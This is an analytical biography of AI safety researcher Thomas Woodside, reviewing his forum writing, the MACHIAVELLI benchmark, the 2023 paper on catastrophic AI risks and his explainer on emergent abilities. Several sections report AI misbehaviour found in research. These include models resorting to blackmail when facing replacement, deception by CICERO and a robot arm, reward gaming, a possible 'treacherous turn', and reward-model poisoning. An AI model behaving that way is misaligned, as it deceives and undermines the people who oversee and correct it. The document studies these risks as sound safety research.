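# Thomas Woodside's career in AI safety research and state AI policy

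## Education and first safety research, to early 2023

Thomas Woodside trained as a computer scientist and now works on AI safety policy in the United States. He started in technical research, moved to a fellowship in which he explained the technology to policymakers, and then co-founded the Secure AI Project, one of three organisations that sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models. The law deals with much the same subject as his undergraduate writing a few years earlier, which was about how incentives and safety culture shape what AI developers do.

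In 2022 Woodside took leave from Yale University to work for Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who was finishing a doctorate at UC Berkeley. In 2023 he co-wrote "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" with Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika. He then became a junior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The exact start and end dates of most of his posts are undocumented.

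A few terms recur throughout his work. In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour by training on data rather than following rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; SB 53 defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. Machine learning safety researchers look for ways to keep trained systems reliable when inputs are unusual or designed to cause failures, to detect when the systems go wrong, and to give them acceptable goals. Much of this research involves creating an evaluation for a particular failing and then trying to improve models' scores on it.

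The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where Woodside did part of his research, is a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022. It conducts AI safety research and tries to enlarge the field, for instance by teaching courses and lending computing power to outside researchers. It is best known for its one-sentence statement of May 2023, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

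### Yale, NASA and Berkeley

According to CSET, Woodside holds a BS in computer science from Yale, worked in machine learning engineering at technology start-ups and at NASA, and then did research in machine learning safety and security at UC Berkeley and CAIS. In a biographical note he published in 2022, as a third-year undergraduate, he wrote that he learned about AI safety after the start-up and NASA work, through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. He next interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, on safety problems involving both language processing and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for results). He then took leave from Yale and worked with Hendrycks, including on AI systems that seek power.

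Woodside posted as ThomasW on forums where safety researchers debate, and he called Hendrycks his employer there. He also helped create parts of an online course in machine learning safety, helped judge a competition for short arguments about AI risk, and kept a public list of examples of AI speeding up AI research. He meant the list mainly as a forecasting aid, since the examples came from scattered fields and he thought nobody was tracking them together. His graduation date is undocumented, but papers from January and March 2023 still list Yale as his affiliation.

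### Pragmatic AI Safety

His first substantial publication was *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of forum posts from 2022. The introduction attributes the whole sequence to Woodside and Hendrycks, and the fifth post, *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), lists Woodside first. There is no record of who drafted which passage. The approach partly predates their partnership, since the introduction describes it as several years' work in academia. They planned six posts, but the sequence has only five and lacks the one meant to give advice on how to do good research.

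Woodside and Hendrycks argued that safety research had not kept pace with deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks). AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips. By 2022 developers were training leading models on thousands. In their view, some safety research was mathematics about hypothetical future systems, but deep learning is hard to describe that exactly. Safety teams in industry studied real models, but their work was often hard to tell from ordinary work on improving models. Woodside and Hendrycks offered their approach as a complement to both, based on three "pillars": the research habits of the machine learning community, a rule against advancing capabilities in the name of safety, and attention to the organisations and incentives around the technology.

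The second post, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, makes the case for these habits. Empirical machine learning advances when researchers reduce a vague, distant goal to a small testable version, score every attempt on the same measure so that many people can compete to improve it, and submit the results to anonymous reviewers. The post acknowledges the obvious faults of this process, but it had produced advances in protein folding and superhuman poker play. The same process might work on honesty or resistance to attack if someone could measure them in a similar way.

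Recruiting was also a motive. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks argued that research relevant only to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would not attract enough people in time. He proposed winning over the machine learning community with interesting problems and prestige, and leaving the philosophy aside.

This put Woodside and Hendrycks at odds with a common style of safety argument, which they called asymptotic reasoning, in which people assume an all-powerful superintelligence and look for something that could provably contain it. Its proponents rely on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. They argue that a strong enough optimiser will find any hole in a safeguard. Woodside and Hendrycks replied that this treats the safeguard as fixed. Companies maximise profit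 but mostly do not hire assassins, because governments watch them and push back. Other AI systems could restrain a dangerous one in a similar way, as long as no single system is vastly more powerful than the rest and the systems do not collude. They conceded that collusion is a serious worry. They also thought that raising a system from 99.9% to 99.99% safe is well worth doing, because it cuts failures by a factor of ten.

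The third pillar, the "sociotechnical" view, comes from engineers who study industrial accidents and who look past the broken part to the production pressures, regulation and safety culture around it. Woodside and Hendrycks objected to the habit of asking how a project directly reduces one specific risk, because the question filters out slow and indirect causes. They drew the further conclusion that the field should spread its bets, as an investor does. One reader pointed out a flaw in the analogy: investors diversify to reduce variance, and a person who wants only the lowest probability of catastrophe has no reason to care about variance. (The reader still favoured some diversity, for the information it brings.)

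Policy is one of those indirect causes, and Woodside defended it well before he worked in it. Responding to a comparison between AI policy and campaigns against plastic straws, Woodside, posting as ThomasW, argued that anyone can calculate that straws are a tiny part of the pollution problem, but that nothing similar holds for policy, since a more cooperative world would develop AI far more prudently. He added that this did not make policy tractable.

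### The rule on capabilities externalities

A capabilities externality occurs when safety research also makes AI systems more capable in general. Under the sequence's rule, researchers should keep this effect minimal and show that they have done so by measuring it, not by trusting intuition. General capabilities include prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions, but not specialised uses such as climate modelling. The worry is that a safety field of thousands of people that also sped up AI would bring forward the danger it was meant to reduce.

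A graph in the fourth post illustrates the idea by plotting models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, against their anomaly detection, the ability to flag images unlike those they trained on. Anomaly detection is scored as the chance that the detector ranks a random strange image above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. The models fall roughly along a rising line, which means that a researcher can improve anomaly detection simply by building a better classifier. This approach has a limit, because the line reaches only about 88% when extended to perfect accuracy. By the post's standard, only methods that land above the line count as safety work.

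Woodside and Hendrycks note that in most anomaly detection research, researchers freeze a trained classifier and test whether a new formula for turning its outputs into an anomaly score catches more unfamiliar images than the old one. If it does, detection improves while ImageNet accuracy stays the same, because the classifier hasn't changed.

Preference learning does not separate safety from general capabilities. People choose the better of two summaries of a text, for example, and developers train the model towards their choices. The safety aim is for the model to do what people mean, but people prefer the output of smarter models, so the training also rewards general competence. The authors recommended teaching models about moral values directly, because such values carry much less information about how to perform tasks. They made a similar distinction within truthful AI, arguing that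 accurate beliefs are a capability, whereas honesty, meaning that a model reports the beliefs it has, is a safety property that researchers can pursue separately.

The fifth post applies this analysis to about a dozen research areas and lists criticisms of each. Woodside and Hendrycks acknowledge that adversarial examples written by humans, which are used to make language models harder to fool, also seem to improve general capabilities. By contrast, training models to avoid gaining power makes them less useful, and they ask what military would want such a model.

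### Objections and replies

Some readers thought the sequence dismissed theory too quickly. One found it ironic that a series on safety gave so much space to how researchers had advanced capabilities, and argued that theorists had predicted failures which later appeared in real systems. In a reply marked as not reviewed by Hendrycks, ThomasW agreed that people should work on theory if trial-and-error engineering can never make AI safe, but he rejected that premise. He also took the scarcity of usable theory in deep learning as a bad sign for a theory of safety. Another reader brought up cryptography, where the pursuit of proofs has succeeded. ThomasW answered that even RSA, which is widely used in internet encryption, relies on the assumption that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently, and that proofs about an algorithm don't keep a private key secret. Neither exchange settles much,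 because the underlying dispute is about whether future AI systems will tolerate small errors.

Another reader asked who would enforce the rule, since a company that held back would lose to one that did not. This is a good objection to any voluntary norm among researchers, and legislation is one possible answer.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a companion paper that Woodside did not co-write, proposed applying the rule through "x-risk sheets", questionnaires in which researchers explain how their paper bears on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). A critic expected people to game the sheets. ThomasW thought vagueness and social influence were easier to game. He argued that a sheet at least commits its author to a specific claim that others can attack, and gave the same reason for having written *Pragmatic AI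 Safety*. He wanted the sheets for papers that seek AI safety funding or claim to be about safety, and would have worried if every conference required them.

The most damaging criticism came in a forum debate after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A researcher argued that the rule would make people abandon realistic safety work for trivial delays. He preferred to score a project by its safety progress minus some factor X times its acceleration of AI. Under this formula, a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities beats a project that yields one unit of safety and no capabilities, as long as X is below nine. He guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities entirely, they would speed up AI by less than 1%. He also observed that reliable and honest models sell better, so even the approved research areas help the industry.

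A defender of the rule replied that commercial value and general capability are different things, and that only general capability is easy to measure. The defender also argued that a firm rule is safer than weighing each case, because people under competitive pressure will talk themselves into whatever they already wanted to do. The defender cited InstructGPT, a project by an alignment team at OpenAI, as work that led to ChatGPT's earlier release and drew billions of dollars into the race. Neither side had measured anything. The critic called the 1% a rough guess, and the defender didn't estimate how much sooner ChatGPT arrived because of InstructGPT. The case for requiring safety papers to report their effect on capabilities holds up better after this exchange than the case for the near-ban.

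Others reject the distinction between safety and capabilities. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) treats safety and alignment as AI capabilities that matter more as the stakes rise, although it denies that safety will be solved on its own. In an undated note under the name TW123, Woodside called the argument over alignment and capabilities "often misdirected" and suggested asking two other questions about a piece of research: whether it has a chance of reducing existential risk, counting any harm from faster timelines, and whether the market, government or social status already rewards it enough. A project that modestly advances capabilities could pass that test.

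### The papers of early 2023

Woodside's profile at the Federation of American Scientists mentions two published machine learning papers without naming them. They are very probably MAUD and the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, the only two conference papers listed in the bibliography *Thomas Woodside*. He was one of ten authors on each, and his share of the work is undocumented.

Wang, Scardigli and colleagues (2023) built *MAUD*, a reading test that is based on corporate merger agreements and has little to do with safety. It contains over 39,000 examples and over 47,000 expert annotations. The models they trained did much better than chance on most questions but had a lot of room for improvement on a large subset.

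In March 2023 Woodside also published the essay *Artificial Influence* with a fellow Yale author (Burtell and Woodside, 2023). It argues that AI could tailor persuasion to each person at enormous scale, and that systems that form lasting relationships with users would persuade them even more strongly. It warns that this could contribute to humans losing control of their own future. The essay examines prohibition, identification of AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies as responses, an early sign of Woodside's interest in law.

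The MACHIAVELLI benchmark is closer to the 2022 programme, which had called for ways to measure and steer the moral conduct of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. For "Do the Rewards Justify the Means?", Pan and colleagues (2023) assembled 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes, most of which involve dealings with other people. An agent reads a scene, picks one of the listed actions and earns reward for reaching the game's achievements. Labelling so many scenes by hand would have been too expensive, so the team had a language model mark which ones involved deception, injury, gaining power and other such conduct. They then totalled each agent's ethical violations, harm to others' wellbeing and power-seeking, and compared the totals with those of an agent choosing at random.

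Agents trained purely for reward tended to behave worse, which the paper described as "some tension" between reward and ethics. Telling a language model agent to behave morally, or giving a reward-trained agent an artificial conscience that penalised harmful actions, reduced the harm but usually also lowered the reward somewhat. A game labelled by a language model is a rough proxy for real-world behaviour, and the agents of early 2023 were weak. Newer tests use more realistic settings. In Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated office work when they faced replacement, though the experimenters had deliberately left them few other options.

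## The 2023 paper on catastrophic AI risks

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four ways AI could cause a catastrophe. People could use AI to do harm on purpose. Competition could push companies and armies into relying on unsafe systems. AI developers could have serious accidents. And people could lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. The paper came out in June 2023, a month after CAIS released a one-sentence statement that did not explain how AI could cause a catastrophe, and was last revised in October 2023.

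When the Center for AI Safety announced the paper in its newsletter, it cited a poll at a Yale summit in which 42% of chief executives agreed that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. The Center wanted to explain to people who read such headlines why AI is so risky, since most existing accounts covered only one danger or addressed specialists. The three authors, who usually wrote for AI researchers, simplified their style for this paper and added drawings and short fictional stories.

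The paper has no public breakdown of who wrote what, and the acknowledgments list five other people who helped with drafting. The pages on evolution draw heavily on Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and those on power-seeking draw heavily on work by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The paper cites three works that Woodside wrote or co-wrote: *Artificial Influence*, on persuasion; his list of cases in which AI speeds up AI research; and the MACHIAVELLI benchmark.

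"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" defines catastrophic risks as dangers of very large-scale harm, and counts both extinction and permanent dictatorship as existential risks. The paper is closer to a safety engineer's list of what could go wrong than to a forecast. It acknowledges that some of its scenarios are more likely than others and that some are mutually exclusive.

### Malicious use

The discussion of the first category begins with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with poison gas in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world but lacked the means. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could supply such groups with expertise. Engineered pathogens worry them most, because an epidemic spreads without further effort by the attacker and can spread faster than public health authorities can respond.

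The number of people able to start a pandemic matters a great deal in this argument, because one attacker is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a one in 10,000 chance of trying. The chance of at least one attempt is about 1% if there are 100 such people and about 63% if there are 10,000. AI could therefore make an attack likely by giving more people the ability, even if nobody became more malicious.

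Governments and companies can misuse AI too, for propaganda, censorship and surveillance. A dictatorship that automates its surveillance no longer needs millions of cooperative officials. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands protects against terrorists but gives those few more power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* acknowledges this problem and calls for a balance between the two risks.

The recommendations in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" still lean towards restriction. The paper calls for strict access controls on AI for biological research and for developers to remove biological data from the training of general-purpose models. Companies would offer dangerous capabilities only through cloud services, after checking who the customer is, and would have to show that a model poses minimal risk before letting anyone download it. Developers would be legally liable for harm. The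 paper also recommends ordinary public health measures, such as monitoring wastewater for pathogens.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that restrictions on models put the defences in the wrong place. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether its user is a marketer or a fraudster, so restrictions will either block honest users or fail to stop attackers. They would rather improve email filters and, for biological threats, the screening of orders for dangerous materials. In a second essay published by the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as information.

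This is the weakest point in the 2023 paper's argument. A chatbot that explains the theory creates few new attackers if practical skill is the main obstacle, but the number could rise, as the paper warns, if AI can also coach people through the practical work.

Computer security has produced more direct evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models have improved the detection of software flaws, though they note that automated tools were already far better at it than unaided people. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, under its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could secure their software. This closely resembles the restricted access that the 2023 paper recommends. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

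### The AI race

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They argue that as weapons and military intelligence systems get faster, commanders who wait for human decisions fall behind, so each side hands more control to machines. A false alarm could then set off retaliation and counter-retaliation before anyone understood what had happened. They compare this "flash war" with the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The case for a flash war between AI systems rests on analogy, since none has occurred.

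*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses a hypothetical leader to show why someone might accept such a danger. The leader sees a 10% chance of human extinction from automating weapons and a 99% chance of losing a war without automating them. If automation removed the risk of defeat, the leader would do better to refrain only if extinction were more than about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). Most people would call extinction far worse than that, but a government that sees the war as a fight for national survival might not. The percentages are invented, so the example shows only that a race can make sense to each participant while endangering everyone.

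The paper uses historical cases to illustrate the effects of competitive pressure on companies. Ford, under pressure from imports, developed the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing's rivalry with Airbus contributed to two crashes of the 737 Max, which killed 346 people. The paper predicts similar haste in AI, followed by a gradual handover of work and decisions to machines until people can no longer manage without them.

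They then treat competition as a form of natural selection, which, according to the biologist Richard Lewontin, occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and multiply at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build new models from successful old ones, and the market makes some far more common than others. They go on to argue that selection favours "selfish" systems, a claim that depends largely on their definition. They call an AI selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, regardless of intent, so software that makes workers redundant qualifies. Such software obviously spreads, but it doesn't follow that deception and self-preservation will spread too, because customers also want systems that obey them.

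*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* responds that an AI following the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, and will outperform it wherever detection is poor. This is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on how well people police AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* also acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

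*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends that regulators act before a disaster and hold every company to the same safety standards. It also recommends that companies document their training data, that humans make all decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and that states sign agreements with reliable verification. It suggests that governments may eventually need to take control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

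Narayanan and Kapoor see corporate races as an old problem with a known solution. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and airlines once competed at the expense of safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among driverless car companies, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. They concede that social media was an exception, partly because harms are so hard to trace to a particular product. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument covers only half of this category.

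Both sides want companies to be regulated but disagree about whether regulation will come in time. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that rivals can match the best models within months. If so, a developer that pauses for safety will quickly lose its lead, which supports the other side's argument.

### Organisational risks

Disasters also happen without a race. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl and the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Sverdlovsk is an odd example of this, since the Soviet weapons programme had rivals. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag covered the indicator lights that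 would have shown operators a valve was closed.

Engineers understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. Flaws in AI systems can also go unnoticed through a long record of success. KataGo was playing Go at a superhuman level when researchers discovered a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

The paper's best example of an AI accident comes from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue texts in a positive tone. People compared samples of its writing, and a second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Training then pushed the language model to maximise this quantity:

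r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the language model now gives to a text, and ρ is the probability it gave before this training. The second term penalizes drifting away from natural language, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent English that scored as low as possible. The people rating the samples had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

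A brief trial run or an automatic alarm on the model's output might have exposed the error. The raters had no means of stopping the run, and the researchers were asleep and found the problem only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. The incident shows that one wrong sign can reverse a training objective, and that the people closest to the problem may lack the power to act. It proves little about catastrophe, because the model was small and the consequences were minor.

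Hendrycks and colleagues embellish the story a little by describing the output as "hate-filled" as well as sexually explicit. Neither the original paper nor OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) mentions hateful output. They are also careless with an anecdote that the US Air Force once set the unlocking codes for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros. The article they cite for it has the Air Force's denial in its headline.

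"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" recommends using several safeguards, on the assumption that any single one will fail. This is the "Swiss cheese model", in which each layer has holes but the next layer covers them. If three safeguards each miss one fault in ten, and they fail independently, only one fault in a thousand gets through all three. Independence is hard to achieve because a company in a hurry may cut testing, security and staff training at the same time, causing the layers to fail together.

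*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends that AI companies hire outside teams to attack their systems, release models in stages, prepare plans for emergencies and protect their models from theft. It also calls for a chief risk officer to review major decisions and for internal auditors to report directly to the board. Under its proposals, a company would have to present positive evidence that its plans are safe before training a powerful model, and at least 30% of its research scientists would work on safety. The paper defines safety research as work that improves safety relative to general capabilities, the same rule used in *Pragmatic AI Safety*.

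These are the paper's best-supported proposals, since they come from industries that have reduced accidents. They depend on organisations learning from their failures, but organisations still have a poor record of doing so. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, warns that serious incidents may go unreported even under European law. It cites an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, another at the software service RubyGems in May 2026, and a breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

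### Rogue AIs

The last category concerns AI systems that pursue goals against people's interests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways this could happen, some much better supported by evidence than others.

Proxy gaming occurs when an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the job. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat racing game that awards points for hitting targets. The agent circled through the same three targets indefinitely, crashing and catching fire, and scored higher than it could have by finishing the race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that more capable systems will find more such loopholes, including harmful ones.

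Goal drift is a change in an AI's goals after deployment. People often want money at first for what it buys and later for its own sake. The authors think a reinforcement learning agent could similarly come to value whatever usually accompanies its reward. They call the paper's section on goal drift their "most speculative", which is fair because nearly all its support comes from human psychology and history.

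The paper argues that AI agents may seek power because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. Even a robot that only fetches coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. In an OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded only for staying hidden in a game of hide and seek learned to build shelters from nearby objects, which shows that training can produce useful intermediate goals. Seeking power over people is a much bigger step, and the paper presents it as the conclusion of premises that are "plausible but not certain": companies will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, imperfectly controlled agents will be easier to build than safe ones, and some of them will seek power.

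Deception would make the other problems harder to detect. A robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. CICERO, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, misled its supposed allies. The paper's worst case is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during tests and pursues its own goals once people depend on it. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's engine software, which lowered emissions only under test conditions. The comparison illustrates well why passing a test may prove little, but engineers designed that software to cheat, whereas an AI would have to learn to.

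Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from the boat race. They expect such agents to be more useless than dangerous in the real world, because companies try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and one that misreads instructions will fail early. These trials work much less well against an AI that behaves well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that case separately, as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question.

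Recent evidence has made some mechanisms less speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, and the blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 office simulations is similar evidence. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a failure much like the OpenAI sign flip, but caused by data. Researchers trained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. The model's preferences then reversed in seven other areas. Since developers use reward models to train other systems, a small amount of bad data could do wide damage. None of this shows that an AI could seize power, and the hardest steps in the argument remain untested.

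Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to avoid giving AI open-ended goals and to keep it away from critical infrastructure until they can show that it is safe. They propose that the United States, China and other countries build a shared "off-switch" for AI systems, and that cloud providers be liable for dangerous agents running on their machines. They also call for research on how to make reward models harder to fool, make AI more honest, understand models' internals and remove hidden capabilities.

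### How the risks combine

The four categories describe causes, so one disaster can involve several of them. In one example, a company in a race saves money on security, someone steals its model, and a malicious group uses it. In another, a hurried company mistakes a capability advance for safety work, which speeds up the race and leaves less time to learn how to control the next system. This overlap is probably the paper's most useful idea, because it explains why measures against ordinary failures such as theft or poor testing could also prevent extreme ones. It also makes the overall risk very hard to calculate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that the chance of an existential catastrophe should be negligible, for example below 0.001% per century, and that it is now far too high, but doesn't derive a figure for the current chance.

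Narayanan and Kapoor reject such probabilities because there are no similar past events from which to estimate them. They also divide AI risks differently, into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risks such as inequality, job losses and the decline of the free press. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity, the systemic risks matter most. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses. The 2023 paper covers both types, but its four headings don't separate them.

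The practical dispute is mostly about restricting access. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments can track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and so could slow AI development without spying on everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI has no equivalent of uranium, since the techniques are widely known and rivals soon catch up. They fear that governments would need ever harsher controls, and prefer to improve society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Both sides have a point. Chip controls might delay the first system with a dangerous ability but would do less about the cheaper copies that follow, and a delay helps only if people use it to prepare.

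Others reject the comparison with past technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has changed the labour market slowly so far, but argues that its risks are abnormal because new abilities surprise even the developers. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual, though its author thinks the pair's policy conclusions may be correct. Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson that their argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. For misuse, they rely on the balance between attack and defence, which can shift with each new model.

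### Use in teaching and policy

The paper's clearest influence is in education. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, has a chapter called *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* with the same four categories and mixture of specific hazards and stories.

Its effect on policy is harder to establish. CAIS also published a shorter version to make the recommendations more accessible. Even Kapoor and Narayanan support some of them, such as transparency and outside audits, and complained in 2026 that the federal government had yet to act on them. California's SB 53 also addresses catastrophic risk but defines it much more narrowly than the paper does, with thresholds for casualties and damage. That overlap alone does not show legislators drew on the paper.

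## Explaining AI to policymakers and the fight over SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

Woodside worked as a Horizon Junior Fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that studies how new technologies affect national security and writes mainly for people in government. The fellowship was a programme of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks.

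He worked on CSET's Foundational Research Grants team, which funds technical AI research. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, directed the team. His profile at the Federation of American Scientists describes his job as bridging the divide between technical and policy discussions of AI. His start date is undocumented, but the fellowship ended in May 2024. Nearly everything he published at CSET came out that year, and most of it deals with how little anyone can predict about what an AI model will do.

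### The explainer on emergent abilities

In April 2024 CSET published Woodside's explainer on emergent abilities in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Journalists and members of Congress had started using the word "emergence", and he thought many of them were confused about it.

"Emergent" has two senses. In the study of complex systems, behaviour is emergent if it is hard to work out by looking at the parts. For example, nobody could predict what an ant colony will do by examining one ant. By this definition everything a neural network learns is emergent, because programmers write the training procedure and only afterwards find out which abilities it has produced. In the second sense, which is narrower and more worrying, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as developers scale up a model with more data, computing power and parameters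 (the numbers that training adjusts).

As language models grow, they get steadily and predictably better at guessing the next word of a text. Their performance on particular tasks improves much less evenly. For example, they were poor at adding three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by researchers mostly at Google, collected many such cases and defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Woodside pointed out that this definition leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, though the paper relied on both. Under that definition, a professional basketball player's skills are also emergent, because the player lacked them at age five.

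Three Stanford researchers, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give no partial credit. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit), and the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then p¹⁰. At 50% accuracy per token, it gets only about one answer in a thousand right. At 80% it gets about 11% right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 95% it gets 60%. A model that improves steadily at each token therefore seems to have no ability for a long time and then to acquire it suddenly.

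According to *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the team examined 29 metrics and found smooth improvement on 25. The other four were all harsh metrics of the kind just described. The team also noticed that nobody had reported emergent abilities in image models, whose makers use gentler scoring. When Schaeffer applied a harsh metric to an image model, a sudden jump appeared. This is probably the team's best evidence, since they deliberately produced the effect by changing only the scoring.

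Woodside accepted the Stanford paper's arithmetic but not all the conclusions people drew from it. The House Science Committee had written that the paper left the idea of emergent abilities "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". But the Google-led group had itself warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement. And all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, because a program that almost works isn't much more useful than one that doesn't work at all.

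His more important objection was that the Stanford team devised its smooth metrics after others had discovered the jumps. Forecasting a jump requires knowing beforehand which smooth quantity to track and how it relates to the ability. That is easy for addition and very hard for something like planning a biological attack. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had tested whether language models helped teams write such plans, and participants spent hundreds of hours on the task. The models of the time didn't seem to help. Nobody knows what the equivalent of per-token accuracy would be for that task. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", which goes well beyond what the experiments showed.

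Testing a finished model is easier than predicting its abilities in advance, but it also has limits. Researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to carry out the trials on biological weapons. Asking a model to think step by step can greatly improve its mathematics without further training, so early tests may understate what it can do. A test can usually show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated the following year's models on certain tasks, though predictions made in 2022 were much more accurate.

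CSET's explainer ends by recommending more research into predicting and measuring what models can do, including their effects outside the laboratory. Woodside reasoned that a sudden gain in a dangerous ability leaves little time to prepare, and gave the example of a model that abruptly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws. Two years later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of this kind of ability, although the case doesn't show whether the gain was predictable.

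The debate has since narrowed. Scoring clearly explains many of the jumps, but it may not explain all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their next-word prediction passes a threshold, even under smooth metrics. Schaeffer and a larger group then found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, and both change with scale. In May 2026 Stanford HAI reported that researchers had used statistical methods from educational testing to greatly cut the computing needed to predict how the largest models will scale. Woodside's view that the jumps are not magic but are hard to predict has held up well.

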